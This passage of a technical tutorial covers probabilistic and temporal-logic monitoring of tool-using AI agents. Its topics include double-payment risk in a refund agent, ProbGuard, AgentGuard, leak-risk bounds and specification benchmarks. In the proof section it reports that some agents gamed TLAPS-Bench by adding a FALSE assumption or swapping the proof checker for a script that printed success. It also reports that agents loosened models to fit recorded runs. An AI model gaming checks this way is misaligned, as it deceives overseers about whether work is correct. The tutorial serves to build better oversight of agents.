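Suppose the shop doesn't use an idempotency key. Each call to `pay_refund` has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The company pays and confirms | 0.90 |
| The company pays, but the call times out | 0.06 |
| The call times out and the company doesn't pay | 0.04 |

After a timeout, the agent retries with probability 0.5 and otherwise hands the case to a person. Here is the model in the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker:

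```
dtmc
module refund
  phase : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 paying, 1 timed out,
                          // 2 confirmed, 3 handed over
  sent  : [0..2] init 0;  // refunds sent (2 = two or more)

  [] phase=0 -> 0.90 : (phase'=2) & (sent'=min(sent+1,2))
              + 0.06 : (phase'=1) & (sent'=min(sent+1,2))
              + 0.04 : (phase'=1);
  [] phase=1 -> 0.5 : (phase'=0) + 0.5 : (phase'=3);
  [] phase>1 -> true;
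endmodule
```

The first line means "discrete-time Markov chain". Each command applies when the condition before the arrow is true, and the part after the arrow lists the possible changes with their probabilities. As in TLA+, a prime marks a variable's new value.

The query is P=?[F sent=2], and one can work out the answer by hand. Let x₀ be the probability of a double payment when the agent is about to pay and the company has sent nothing, and x₁ the same probability when the company has already sent one refund. In the second case, any further payment is a double payment, and only an unpaid timeout followed by a retry leads back to the same position:

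x₁ = 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 × x₁, so x₁ = 0.96 / 0.98 ≈ 0.980.

From the start, the agent can reach the second case through a paid timeout and a retry, or return to the start through an unpaid timeout and a retry:

x₀ = 0.06 × 0.5 × x₁ + 0.04 × 0.5 × x₀, so x₀ = 0.03 × 0.980 / 0.98 ≈ 0.030.

The shop pays the customer at least twice in about 3.0% of refunds, which exceeds a 1% limit. A query can also limit the number of steps. P=?[F≤3 sent=2] gives the probability of a double payment within three steps, enough for one payment, one decision and a second payment. The result is 2.88%, so nearly all double payments come from the first retry.

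The same model gives the probability of every outcome:

| Final outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| One payment, confirmed | 91.84% |
| Two or more payments | 3.00% |
| Handed over after one payment | 3.12% |
| Handed over with nothing paid | 2.04% |

If an employee later pays the refunds in the third row by hand, the share of double payments rises to about 6.1%.

The shop can use the model to compare repairs. If the shop changes only how often the agent retries, the agent can retry after at most about 17% of timeouts without exceeding the limit, and it would then hand over about 8% of refunds, up from 5%. An idempotency key reduces the probability of a double payment by the agent to zero, so the shop can allow as many retries as it likes.

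### Probability or worst case?

The figure of 3.0% depends on the agent retrying half the time. To drop this assumption, one changes `dtmc` to `mdp` and replaces the command for timeouts with two:

```
[] phase=1 -> (phase'=0);
[] phase=1 -> (phase'=3);
```

Now the agent may either retry or hand over after any timeout. The minimum probability of paying twice, Pmin, is 0, because an agent that always hands over never pays twice. An agent that always retries has the maximum probability, Pmax. For that agent, x₁ = 1 and x₀ = 0.06 + 0.04x₀, which gives 6.25%. No pattern of retries gives a higher probability, provided the payment company's probabilities are right.

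Assigning a probability to the agent's choice makes sense when the shop wants a forecast, such as how much money to set aside for double payments, and has records of the same agent doing the same work. Assuming the worst case is better for a safety limit that must still hold with a new language model or when a customer writes "if the payment fails, keep trying". It is also the only option for a new agent with no record.

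The payment company's timeouts need probabilities in either case. If the model treated them as worst-case choices too, every payment could go through and then time out, and Pmax would be 100%. But if a customer can cause timeouts, for example by choosing a particular payment method, the average timeout rate is no longer safe to use.

### How does ProbGuard predict a violation?

In the refund model, someone supplied the probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn them from recorded runs and use the result to warn an agent before it breaks a rule. Their main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. No single action breaks this rule, but the danger grows while the robot is away. ProbGuard works as follows:

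1. **Reduce each situation to a few facts.** An expert chooses true-or-false statements, called predicates. Here they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for too long". Each combination of answers is one state of the chain, except for combinations that can't occur.
2. **Count the steps.** ProbGuard runs the agent repeatedly and counts how often each state follows each other state. In the example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", or 16.85%.
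3. **Smooth the counts.** A step that never occurred in the recordings may still be possible. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every step that the expert's rules allow. If the state above had three allowed successors, the estimate for turning on the stove would become 32/187, or 17.1%, and a step that never occurred would get 1/187, or 0.5%.
4. **Query the chain.** PRISM calculates P=?[G ¬*unsafe*] from the agent's current state, which is the probability that the agent will stay safe from now on.
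5. **Compare with a threshold.** If the probability is below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard intervenes. With a threshold of 0.9, a probability of 0.86 triggers an alert.

ProbGuard can intervene by stopping the agent or adding a warning to its prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the step that makes a violation likely. The language model then chooses the next action. PRISM takes about 430 milliseconds per query, so ProbGuard calculates the answer for every state in advance and looks it up during the run.

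Some rules also need a timer. For the rule "stop within ten seconds of a yellow light", ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, much like the rule automata described earlier, and treats the end of the countdown as an unsafe state.

For the refund agent, the risk of a double payment starts at 3%. After the first timeout it rises to 30%, because 60% of timeouts follow a successful payment and the agent retries half the time. A monitor that requires at least a 90% chance of avoiding a double payment would first intervene at the timeout, before the second payment. But the shop can prevent double payments without prediction, by forbidding a retry until the agent has asked the company about the first payment. Prediction is more useful for rules like the one about the stove, where it's hard to say which action to forbid.

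### What did the experiments find?

In the household experiment, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded 30 runs of each task to learn the chains.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
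| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent at the same threshold was safer but left almost nine in ten tasks unfinished. With warnings, at least 38% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task.

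Without a monitor, the agent was unsafe in two of every five runs, so 30 recordings of a task contained plenty of dangerous steps to learn from. Recordings from a shop that handles refunds would usually contain far fewer. Learning a separate chain for each task also requires running the task many times in a simulator first, which is hard for requests nobody has anticipated.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and doesn't use a language model. These results show that the method works for other kinds of system, but they say little about tool-using agents. In all seven scenarios, ProbGuard gave a warning before the car broke a traffic rule or crashed. How early it did so depended on the threshold:

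| Threshold | Longest warning | Shortest warning | False alarms in safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.84 s | 0.01 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 23.02 s | 0.01 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 38.66 s | 0.77 s | 100% |

ProbGuard's longest advance warning, almost 39 seconds, came at a threshold that also raised false alarms in every safe scenario. At the threshold that raised no false alarms, it gave less than a second of warning in three of the seven scenarios. In one of these, the warning came 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard takes for its calculation.

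### How many runs are enough?

ProbGuard comes with a formal guarantee about its estimates. If p is the true probability of staying safe and p̂ the estimate from the learned chain, then with enough recordings

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated how many recordings this takes for an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05). The household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000. The driving scenarios need between 185 and 1,016, but only for a weaker guarantee without smoothing, where steps that never occurred count as impossible. With smoothing, the number would be impractically large, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time and tiny changes to rare steps greatly affect the result.

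The experiments used 30 traces per driving scenario, far fewer than any of these numbers. The researchers say they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the chains. The refund shop would need a much tighter guarantee, since an error of ten percentage points would make a 1% limit meaningless.

A simpler approach is to run the agent many times and count violations. Suppose the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, n must be large enough that a rate of 0.1% would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time:

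0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The shop therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a violation. Thirty clean runs show only that the rate is below about 9.5%. If one violation occurs, the number of runs needed rises to about 4,700. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for any number of failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound, and uses it for the error rates of individual tools.

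The runs also have to be independent. Suppose 1% of the shop's orders are paid for with two cards, and these orders always lead to a violation. If the shop tests 30 orders 100 times each, the chance that none of the 30 is a two-card order is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The shop would probably see no violations in 3,000 runs, even though the true violation rate is ten times the limit. It should instead test 3,000 different orders, drawn from the same distribution as real orders.

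*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a test for whether an agent's runs are independent. If they are, an agent that succeeds with probability R succeeds k times in a row with probability Rᵏ. When runs of the same task share a hidden cause, such as the task's difficulty, the probability of k straight successes is higher. A large gap between the measured rate of k straight successes and Rᵏ is a sign that the runs aren't independent.

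A chain can reduce the number of runs needed because it combines steps measured separately. The shop could take the timeout rates from millions of ordinary payments and measure the agent's retries in a simulator where every payment times out. It could then combine the two to estimate the probability of a double payment, even if none has ever occurred. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the chain's states contain everything that affects the next step.

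### What can make the chain wrong?

**Merged histories.** Two situations may look the same in the chain and still lead to different futures. Suppose the payment company's error message differs between paid and unpaid timeouts. The agent reads the message, but the log records only "timeout". Compare two agents:

| | Retries after a paid timeout | Retries after an unpaid timeout | Retries overall | Double payments |
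|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 in 6 | never | 50% | 4.8% |
| Agent B | 1 in 6 | always | 50% | 1.0% |

The logs of both agents look the same, and the chain gives 3.0% for both. More data wouldn't help, because the logs don't record how the agents differ. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers errors from limited sampling but not errors from badly chosen states.

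Some errors of this kind can be detected. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes TraceToChain, a program that compares a chain with a more detailed one where the next step depends on the last *two* states. On 15 artificial data sets with such a dependence, this comparison rejected the simpler chain every time, while a second test, which looked only at how long successful runs took, never rejected it. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests. It hasn't been tried on complete recordings of real agents, and it couldn't distinguish agents A and B.

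In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that a language model's history affects its mistakes. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. They replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, even though the task at that turn was the same. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

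Reasoning models may still be sensitive to other parts of their history. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text into the context caused errors in a count that the model wrote down and read back at every step, but affected much simpler processing within each step far less. An agent that has to remember how many refunds it has paid might have a similar weakness.

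Developers can also design the agent to fit the assumption. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) examines agents whose prompt describes only the current state, so their choices can't depend on the history. Given a complete model of the environment, a program queries the language model in each state the agent can reach, and Storm, another probabilistic model checker, calculates exact probabilities. The refund agent could make its retry decision this way, from a short summary of the order and the payment attempts. Holding a whole conversation with a customer this way would be harder.

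ProbGuard learns its Markov chain from runs without a monitor and doesn't update it afterwards. Warnings change the agent's behavior, but the chain still describes an agent that receives none, so its predictions may be too pessimistic.

Updating the Markov chain from monitored runs can make it underestimate risk. Suppose a monitor blocks every retry after a timeout. After a few weeks, the recent logs contain no double payments and the estimated risk falls to almost zero. If the monitor intervenes only when the estimated risk is high, it stops blocking retries, and the double payments return. To avoid this, the shop should record the calls the agent *proposed* as well as those that ran, and learn the agent's behaviour from the proposed calls.

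A new language model or prompt can change any of the agent's probabilities. Even one word can matter. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) had models continue a sentence about a player who won, then replaced "player" with near-synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male-biased text much more often than "contestant" and "jock". The experiment used small models that completed only a few words, so it doesn't show how much a prompt change affects tool calls. But it's a good reason to measure the probabilities again after every update, restarting the count of 3,000 clean runs from zero. The worst-case figure of 6.25% remains valid because it doesn't depend on those probabilities.

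### Learning while the agent runs

Koohestani's AgentGuard system updates its model continuously. It records each tool call, adds the observed step to a Markov decision process and regularly uses Storm to recalculate the chosen probabilities. A dashboard displays the results and can trigger an alarm. Koohestani applied it to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs, where a high expected number of remaining steps could indicate that the agent is stuck in a loop.

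A continuously learned probabilistic model adapts slowly to changes in the agent if all past steps count equally. Suppose the refund agent has retried after half of 10,000 timeouts, and a new language model then makes it retry every time. After another 1,000 timeouts, the estimated retry rate is still only 55%. Counting only recent steps solves this but leaves fewer observations for each estimate.

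Another problem is the choice of query. Koohestani proposes using Pmax to predict how likely RepairAgent is to fix a bug. But Pmax is the probability of a fix if the agent always makes the best choice, and the real agent may do much worse. Likewise, neither 0% nor 6.25% is a forecast of how often the refund agent pays twice. To forecast either rate, AgentGuard would have to add the observed frequencies of the agent's choices to the model, which would make it a Markov chain.

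AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no measured effect on safety. Developers also have to define the states by hand. *TriCEGAR*, the follow-up by Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), derives the states from recorded runs instead.

### Checking the language model's own probabilities

LLMChecker, a program by Gross and colleagues, builds a Markov chain directly from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), instead of learning the chain from samples. Each state is the complete text so far, which avoids the problem of merged histories because two different histories never share a state.

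LLMChecker needs an enormous number of states, even though it follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total or it reaches a maximum number of tokens, and it groups all other possibilities into a single final state that it doesn't examine further. With a maximum of 15 tokens per step and a total of 80%, checking five tokens of output from Mistral-7B required 255,085 states and more than 13 hours. The longest outputs in the experiments had ten tokens, and a tool call with its arguments can easily be longer.

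The unexamined part also affects how to read the results. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps may keep as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%. LLMChecker calculated a 3.65% probability that Mistral-7B's continuation would contain male-biased text. The true probability is at least that high and could be much higher, because up to two-thirds of the probability may lie outside the model. For the same reason, a result of zero doesn't show that an output is impossible.

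### What if the risks aren't independent?

Solko-Breslin and colleagues address a different kind of uncertainty, which concerns some of the facts that decide whether a proposed call is allowed. Their monitor evaluates the proposed call and the calls so far, but doesn't predict what the agent will do next.

In their example, an agent removes confidential data from file A, combines the result with file B and wants to email the combined file to another company. A classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that A contains confidential data and 0.2 that B does. The tool that removes the data fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

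0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from file A, and 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 in total.

But the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains. Even without independence, the probability that two events both happen is at most the smaller of their probabilities, and the probability that at least one happens is at most their sum. The risk from A is therefore at most 0.1, and the total at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more, it would allow this email under the first calculation but block it under the second.

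The difference can be much larger. Suppose the agent runs the same removal tool twice on one file. If the two failures are independent, the probability that both attempts fail is 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true risk may still be 10%.

An exact worst-case calculation for n facts must consider 2ⁿ combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller optimisation problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case, so if the original probabilities are right, the monitor may block more than necessary but never less.

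The method was tested on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. With a 20% limit on runs of shell commands, a simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of the actions that the exact calculation would block. The new method missed none, blocked nothing unnecessarily, and took about 0.2 seconds on average. However, the test used random numbers as probabilities and compared the results with the exact worst-case bound, not with actual data leaks. It therefore shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that it prevents leaks in practice.

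The method also becomes less useful as runs get longer. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of containing confidential data, the worst-case risk is 100%, so the monitor blocks the email under any limit below 100%. If the company knows that the files are independent, it can configure the monitor to assume this, but the risk is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

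## Who writes the specification and the model, and how often are they wrong?

Every check described so far starts from a written rule, and most also need a description of what the tools do. People write these themselves or have a language model write them. A checker doesn't test whether either is right, so it can correctly report success while the refund shop loses money.

The formula may not mean what its author meant. Suppose the shop wants the agent to pay a refund only if a supervisor has approved it:

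G(pay → O approved).

Someone trying to specify that every payment needs prior approval might reverse the rule and write G(approved → F pay), which requires every approval to lead to a payment. An agent that pays every customer without seeking approval satisfies this formula, because no approval ever occurs.

The model may not match the tool. Suppose `pay_refund` is documented as rejecting approvals older than 24 hours, so the payment action in the TLA+ model has the same condition. TLC then confirms that the model satisfies rule 4. But a programmer has switched off the check in the real tool, and on Wednesday the agent pays a refund that was approved on Monday.

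The specification can also lack a rule that matters. None of the shop's four rules mentions the amount. If a supervisor approves €80 and the agent pays €800 five minutes later, the agent still satisfies all four, because it has authenticated the customer, paid once, paid in time and completed the approved refund.

### How well do language models translate rules?

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing the benchmark *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). *Planetarium* tests whether language models can turn English descriptions of planning problems, such as rearranging blocks on a table, into a starting state and a goal written in PDDL, a common language for planning programs. GPT-4o's answers were valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model after extra training,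 Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%.

In most cases, then, a planner given GPT-4o's answer would have found a correct plan for the wrong problem. Two files can describe the same problem differently, so to detect these errors, Zuo and colleagues turned each file into a graph of objects and facts, added goal facts that the text left implicit, and tested whether the two graphs had the same structure. In many of the errors, the models declared types for objects, which the supplied definitions didn't allow but other versions of the same problems often use.

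These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the task concerned starting states and goals, not the order of events in between.

Early results for temporal formulas were also poor. According to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One incorrect formula required an output to change at the exact moment the system entered a mode, which the requirement did not demand.

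Newer models do much better on some tests. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect results on most of its benchmark, with only a few worked examples in the prompt. But several models often reversed the if-then direction of the same requirement, which is the mistake in the refund shop's approval rule. Comparing several models' answers may therefore not reveal this mistake. Another requirement that the researchers had rated as hard caused no errors.

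The difficulty of translating English into temporal logic seems to lie in the structure of the formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 formulas and accepted any answer logically equivalent to the intended one. Success tended to fall as formulas got larger, had more deeply nested temporal operators, or needed a larger automaton. The length of the English text mattered less consistently, so even a short sentence may be mistranslated. CaMeLoT leaves less room for such errors by constraining the form of the rules it extracts from a request, though a rule in a permitted form can still be wrong.

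### Can language models describe a real system?

A model of a system is much longer than a formula, and its author has to decide which details to leave out. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested this on eleven real systems, ranging from a simple lock in an operating system to ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of computers. A language model reads the code and writes a TLA+ model, which can receive four scores:

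| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether TLA+'s parser accepts the model |
| Runtime | The share of the model's actions that TLC can run without an error |
| Conformance | The share of the code's actions whose recorded steps fit the model |
| Invariants | The share of the supplied correctness rules that hold in the model |

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+* reports a newer round of tests on leading language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. On invariants, the weakest model scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%.

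Some language models have trouble even with syntax. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 205 specifications. In the best results, the parser accepted 26.6% of runs, and 8.6% passed the TLC model checker.

A low conformance score can mean that a model reaches states the real system never reaches, or that it lacks states the system does reach. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper had both errors in the part where servers elect a leader. When a server votes again in a new round, ZooKeeper replaces its old vote. Sonnet's model followed a common textbook pattern and kept both votes, so it reached states that ZooKeeper never does. When a message arrives from a later round, ZooKeeper first updates its own round number and then processes the message. Sonnet merged these steps into one condition that blocked the message, so the model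 lacked states that occur in every election.

As with CaMeLoT's simplified plans, extra states can cause false alarms, while missing ones can hide real violations.

In the original 2025 tests, the generated models violated 8.3% of the safety rules and 41.9% of the liveness rules. The liveness violations occurred partly because the models' fairness assumptions were missing or wrong.

*SysMoBench* (2026) uses invariant templates written by its researchers, and a language model only fits them to the names in each TLA+ model. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a language model can work out what a system should guarantee. According to a review of the benchmark, the researchers had given up on having AI write the invariants from scratch.

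Agents that can run tools and correct their work do far better than a language model on its own. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent. SIGOPS reports that it has full conformance and invariant scores on the current benchmark, which the same team built. Specula infers invariants from the code, its documentation and old bug reports, and has to give evidence for each one. It then writes a TLA+ model, compares it with recorded runs of the code, uses TLC to look for violations, and tries to reproduce each violation in the running system.

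Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems. The researchers reported 89 of them, and developers confirmed 68. A run took 1.4 to 9.9 hours, whereas the team's earlier hand-written models took months. These numbers don't show how many bugs Specula missed.

A textbook rule may be wrong for a particular system. In the usual protocol for copying a database across several servers, an entry counts as committed only once most servers have saved it to permanent storage. To save time, MongoDB can be configured to count an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory. Specula found this decision in the code's revision history and used a weaker invariant. Checking the textbook rule would have flagged the developers' deliberate choice as a bug.

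### Does a proof help?

Language models are getting good at proofs. In *TLAPS-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 properties of real systems and protocols in at least one of three attempts, though none of those about ZooKeeper. Strelbytska and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved all 40 tasks in their evaluation. We can't infer much about the language models from this difference, because Strelbytska and colleagues chose properties they already knew to be provable, while *TLAPS-Bench* had removed tasks that agents found easy. Liveness properties were again the hardest to prove. In one version of the 40-task evaluation, the eleven language models solved 58 of 110 liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 for each other kind of property.

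A proof of Spec ⇒ P, like a positive verdict from TLC, covers the specification and not the real tools. It also doesn't show that P is what the shop wanted. For example, a correct proof of G(approved → F pay) shows that payment eventually follows approval, but it doesn't rule out the agent paying without approval.

If a specification's assumptions contradict each other, it allows no runs at all, so any statement about "every run" is true and every property can be proved. One agent in the *TLAPS-Bench* tests added the assumption FALSE so that it could prove anything. Another replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a success message. The benchmark's software blocks both tricks by forbidding new assumptions and rechecking each proof in a clean environment. It wouldn't catch a contradiction that the specification's author had introduced by mistake.

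Attempting a proof can still expose errors, because a false property should have no proof. The *TLAPS-Bench* team found 46 problems in the specifications while preparing the benchmark. One, in a specification of MongoDB, let a single transaction go through two routers (the programs that pass requests to the database) and read data from two different moments. Model checking had missed it because the configuration being checked had only one router.

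Strelbytska and colleagues give a rough idea of how many published properties are doubtful. Their AI translator processed 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property. It marked 2,851 of the properties as unprovable, and the verifier accepted another 1,235 with an empty proof because they were trivial or vacuous. The 2,851 may include correct properties, because the system can't reliably distinguish a false property from a true one that is hard to prove, and some properties rely on assumptions that appear only in TLC's configuration file. The researchers also can't guarantee that their translations keep the original meaning.

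### Do tools behave as documented?

An AI agent's information about a tool comes mainly from the tool's description. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked whether these descriptions are true in four benchmarks. For each tool in three of the benchmarks, they wrote a contract specifying the tool's promised behavior, and each clause taken from a description had to quote its source. A program then ran the tool in a fresh copy of the benchmark, with inputs that satisfied or violated the contract's preconditions, and compared the data before and after the call. They checked the fourth benchmark, MedAgentBench, by reading its code.

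The audit covered 34 tools that are supposed to change data and confirmed seven defects:

- In τ²-bench, a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line promises to check that the line is active. A programmer had commented out this check. The audit program added 40 GB to a suspended line, and the tool billed the customer $80.
- In MedAgentBench, agents update simulated patient records. The benchmark replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully" but changes nothing. Its designers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but not to the agents.
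- In AgentDojo, a tool for booking a rental car includes the end time in its success message but doesn't save it.

The researchers included some of the tools because they knew of a defect, so seven in 34 isn't a defect rate. They later covered all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data. At least five (20%) didn't match their descriptions, 17 passed, and the program couldn't test three. The rate applies only to AgentDojo, and tools in a simulated environment may well be less carefully built than a payment company's.

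Defects like these can affect benchmark scores. MedAgentBench's grader treats the success message as evidence, so its scores for updating records measure whether the agent sent the right request, not whether a record changed. For τ²-bench, Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs in which the agent suspends a line, adds data to it and reactivates it. The benchmark passed all of them until the researchers repaired the tool, then failed them all. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers the defect, so the experiment doesn't show how often real scores are wrong.

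A passing verdict from the audit program is also weak evidence. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 51 faults into real tools. The program detected 11 and missed 33, and the other seven tests gave no usable result. In 29 of the misses, the contract had a clause about the fault, but no test input made the fault visible. (Some of those faults may have had no effect.)

### How can the shop find its own errors?

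**Example traces.** A supervisor who can't read temporal logic can still say whether a particular run is acceptable. Here are three runs and the two versions of the approval rule:

| Run | G(pay → O approved) | G(approved → F pay) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, then payment | true | true |
| Payment without approval | false | true |
| Approval, but the run ends without payment | true | false |

The ordinary successful run doesn't distinguish the formulas, and contracts learned from successful traces have the same problem. A program can search for a run on which the shop's two candidate formulas disagree, but only if someone has thought of the second one. A list of calls without amounts would also hide the €800 payment.

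**Checks for vacuous rules.** A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds vacuously when A never happens. To test for this, the shop can have TLC check that the agent never gets a refund approved. This check should fail, with a counterexample in which a refund is approved. If it passes, the rule that every approved refund finishes is true only because the model has no approved refunds, perhaps due to a misspelled status.

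*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) applies related tests to translated formulas, measuring how many are satisfiable and how many of those are non-trivial. The reversed approval rule would pass both tests. Some rules hold vacuously for a good reason. For example, "If the company sends a second refund, the agent alerts a supervisor" is vacuous in the repaired model because a second refund can't happen there.

The shop can test its TLA+ model by deliberately breaking it. If the shop removes the idempotency key from the model, TLC should find the double payment again. If TLC finds no error, the model probably leaves out the problem that the key solves, such as lost replies.

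Deliberately breaking tools can also reveal missing rules. Bellibatlu and colleagues inserted faults into a small set of practice tools. In 229 cases the fault changed a tool's behaviour, and their checks missed 225 of these. In 119 of the missed cases, no clause in the contract covered the fault. The researchers think the overall figure may overstate how much their method misses, but the 119 cases show how much a contract can leave out. Fault insertion only tests the faults that a person or program chooses to insert, and if a model leaves out amounts, for example, there is no amount in it to change.

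**Conformance tests** compare the model with the real tool. SIGOPS describes a version that cuts a recorded run into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. TLC then checks whether the model allows each step, to identify exactly which action is wrong.

The test covers only what the recordings contain. In one SysMoBench run, one lock operation had no recorded steps because the program never used it. Similarly, if the shop records only payments with fresh approvals, it won't notice that `pay_refund` accepts expired ones. To find out, it has to deliberately attempt a payment with an expired approval. This requires a test account, which may behave differently from the live service.

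A model can also fit the recordings because it allows too much. Cheng, Su and colleagues found that when a recorded run didn't fit the model, AI agents tended to loosen the model until it did. For the refund agent, that could mean removing the approval condition from the payment action. The model would then allow payments without approval as well as every recorded payment. Specula therefore checks the invariants again after each repair to the model.

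When an invariant fails, the model, the invariant or the code may be wrong. If Specula attributes a real bug to the model and tightens the model, recorded runs should later contradict the change, provided they include the faulty behaviour. If it attributes a model error to the code, it won't be able to reproduce the bug. Specula reproduced 98% of the violations it classified as real bugs.

Cheng, Su and colleagues consider human review of generated specifications expensive and unreliable. Quoting the source of each clause, as the audit did, makes review easier because the reviewer can compare one sentence with one formula. Agreement between AI authors is less reassuring. Two sets of AI sessions wrote contracts for the same tools, and the contracts' verdicts agreed in 98 of 99 comparisons, but both sets used the same family of language models and could have misread a sentence in the same way.

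Quotations do not show that a rule is missing. A reviewer who reads the shop's four rules one by one could approve them all without noticing that none limits the amount. The reviewer can spot the omission more easily by starting from the ways the shop could lose money, or from past complaints, and asking which rule would have stopped each one.

### What happens when a tool changes?

Suppose the shop starts allowing partial refunds. Rule 2 now forbids legitimate payments. The contract for `pay_refund` needs a new precondition, the TLA+ model needs amounts, and some of the recorded runs and test inputs no longer apply. Last month's repair also needs rechecking, because two partial refunds on one order must not share an idempotency key.

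Companies with experienced engineers face the same problem. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis asks how the company can keep its code and TLA+ specifications in step as the code changes. The tests also take work. Adding one large system to SysMoBench took a researcher four days, most of them spent making the code record its steps. A system like Specula could cut each update from months of expert work to hours of computing. Someone would still have to decide whether a new violation is a bug or an intended change, such as MongoDB's weaker rule for committed entries.

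The shop can repeat its conformance tests whenever it changes a tool, but a payment company may change its service without warning, so the shop should also run the tests on a schedule. To catch changes to documentation, the audit's software checks that each sentence quoted in a contract still appears word for word in its source, and marks the clause for review if it doesn't. If a programmer disables a check without changing the documentation, every quotation still matches, and only a test that violates the precondition can reveal the change.

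## What must a trace record for history-dependent rules to work?

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026), examines whether existing logs contain the events that rules about the past depend on. The researchers took thousands of agent runs published by other teams, wrote rules in temporal logic, and replayed the runs through the monitoring program MonPoly. They ran no agents during the study, so they checked every rule against the same behaviour.

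### Rules about data and time

The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "First-order" means formulas can contain variables for data, such as a payee or an order number, and "metric" means the temporal operators can have time windows, as in rule 4. According to *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017), each event in MonPoly is a small database that formulas can query. For example, a payment event contains the fact *transfer*(p), where p is the account that receives the money.

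One rule allows payments only to known payees:

G ∀p (*transfer*(p) → O *known_payee*(p)).

The symbol ∀p means "for every p". Both halves of the rule use the same p, so the payee of this transfer must be known. Without the shared variable, the rule would allow a transfer to a stranger as long as the log contained any known payee.

MonPoly searches for violations, so it receives the rule in negated form:

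```
transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE known_payee(p)
```

For each event, it returns every p that makes this formula true. It keeps a table of the payees known so far and compares each new transfer with the table. The first half of the formula keeps the search finite by limiting p to the few account numbers in the current event. Without this limit, the search would have to cover the infinitely many account numbers that have never been known payees.

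The study's 24-hour consent rule for data exports, mentioned earlier alongside rule 4, has the same form:

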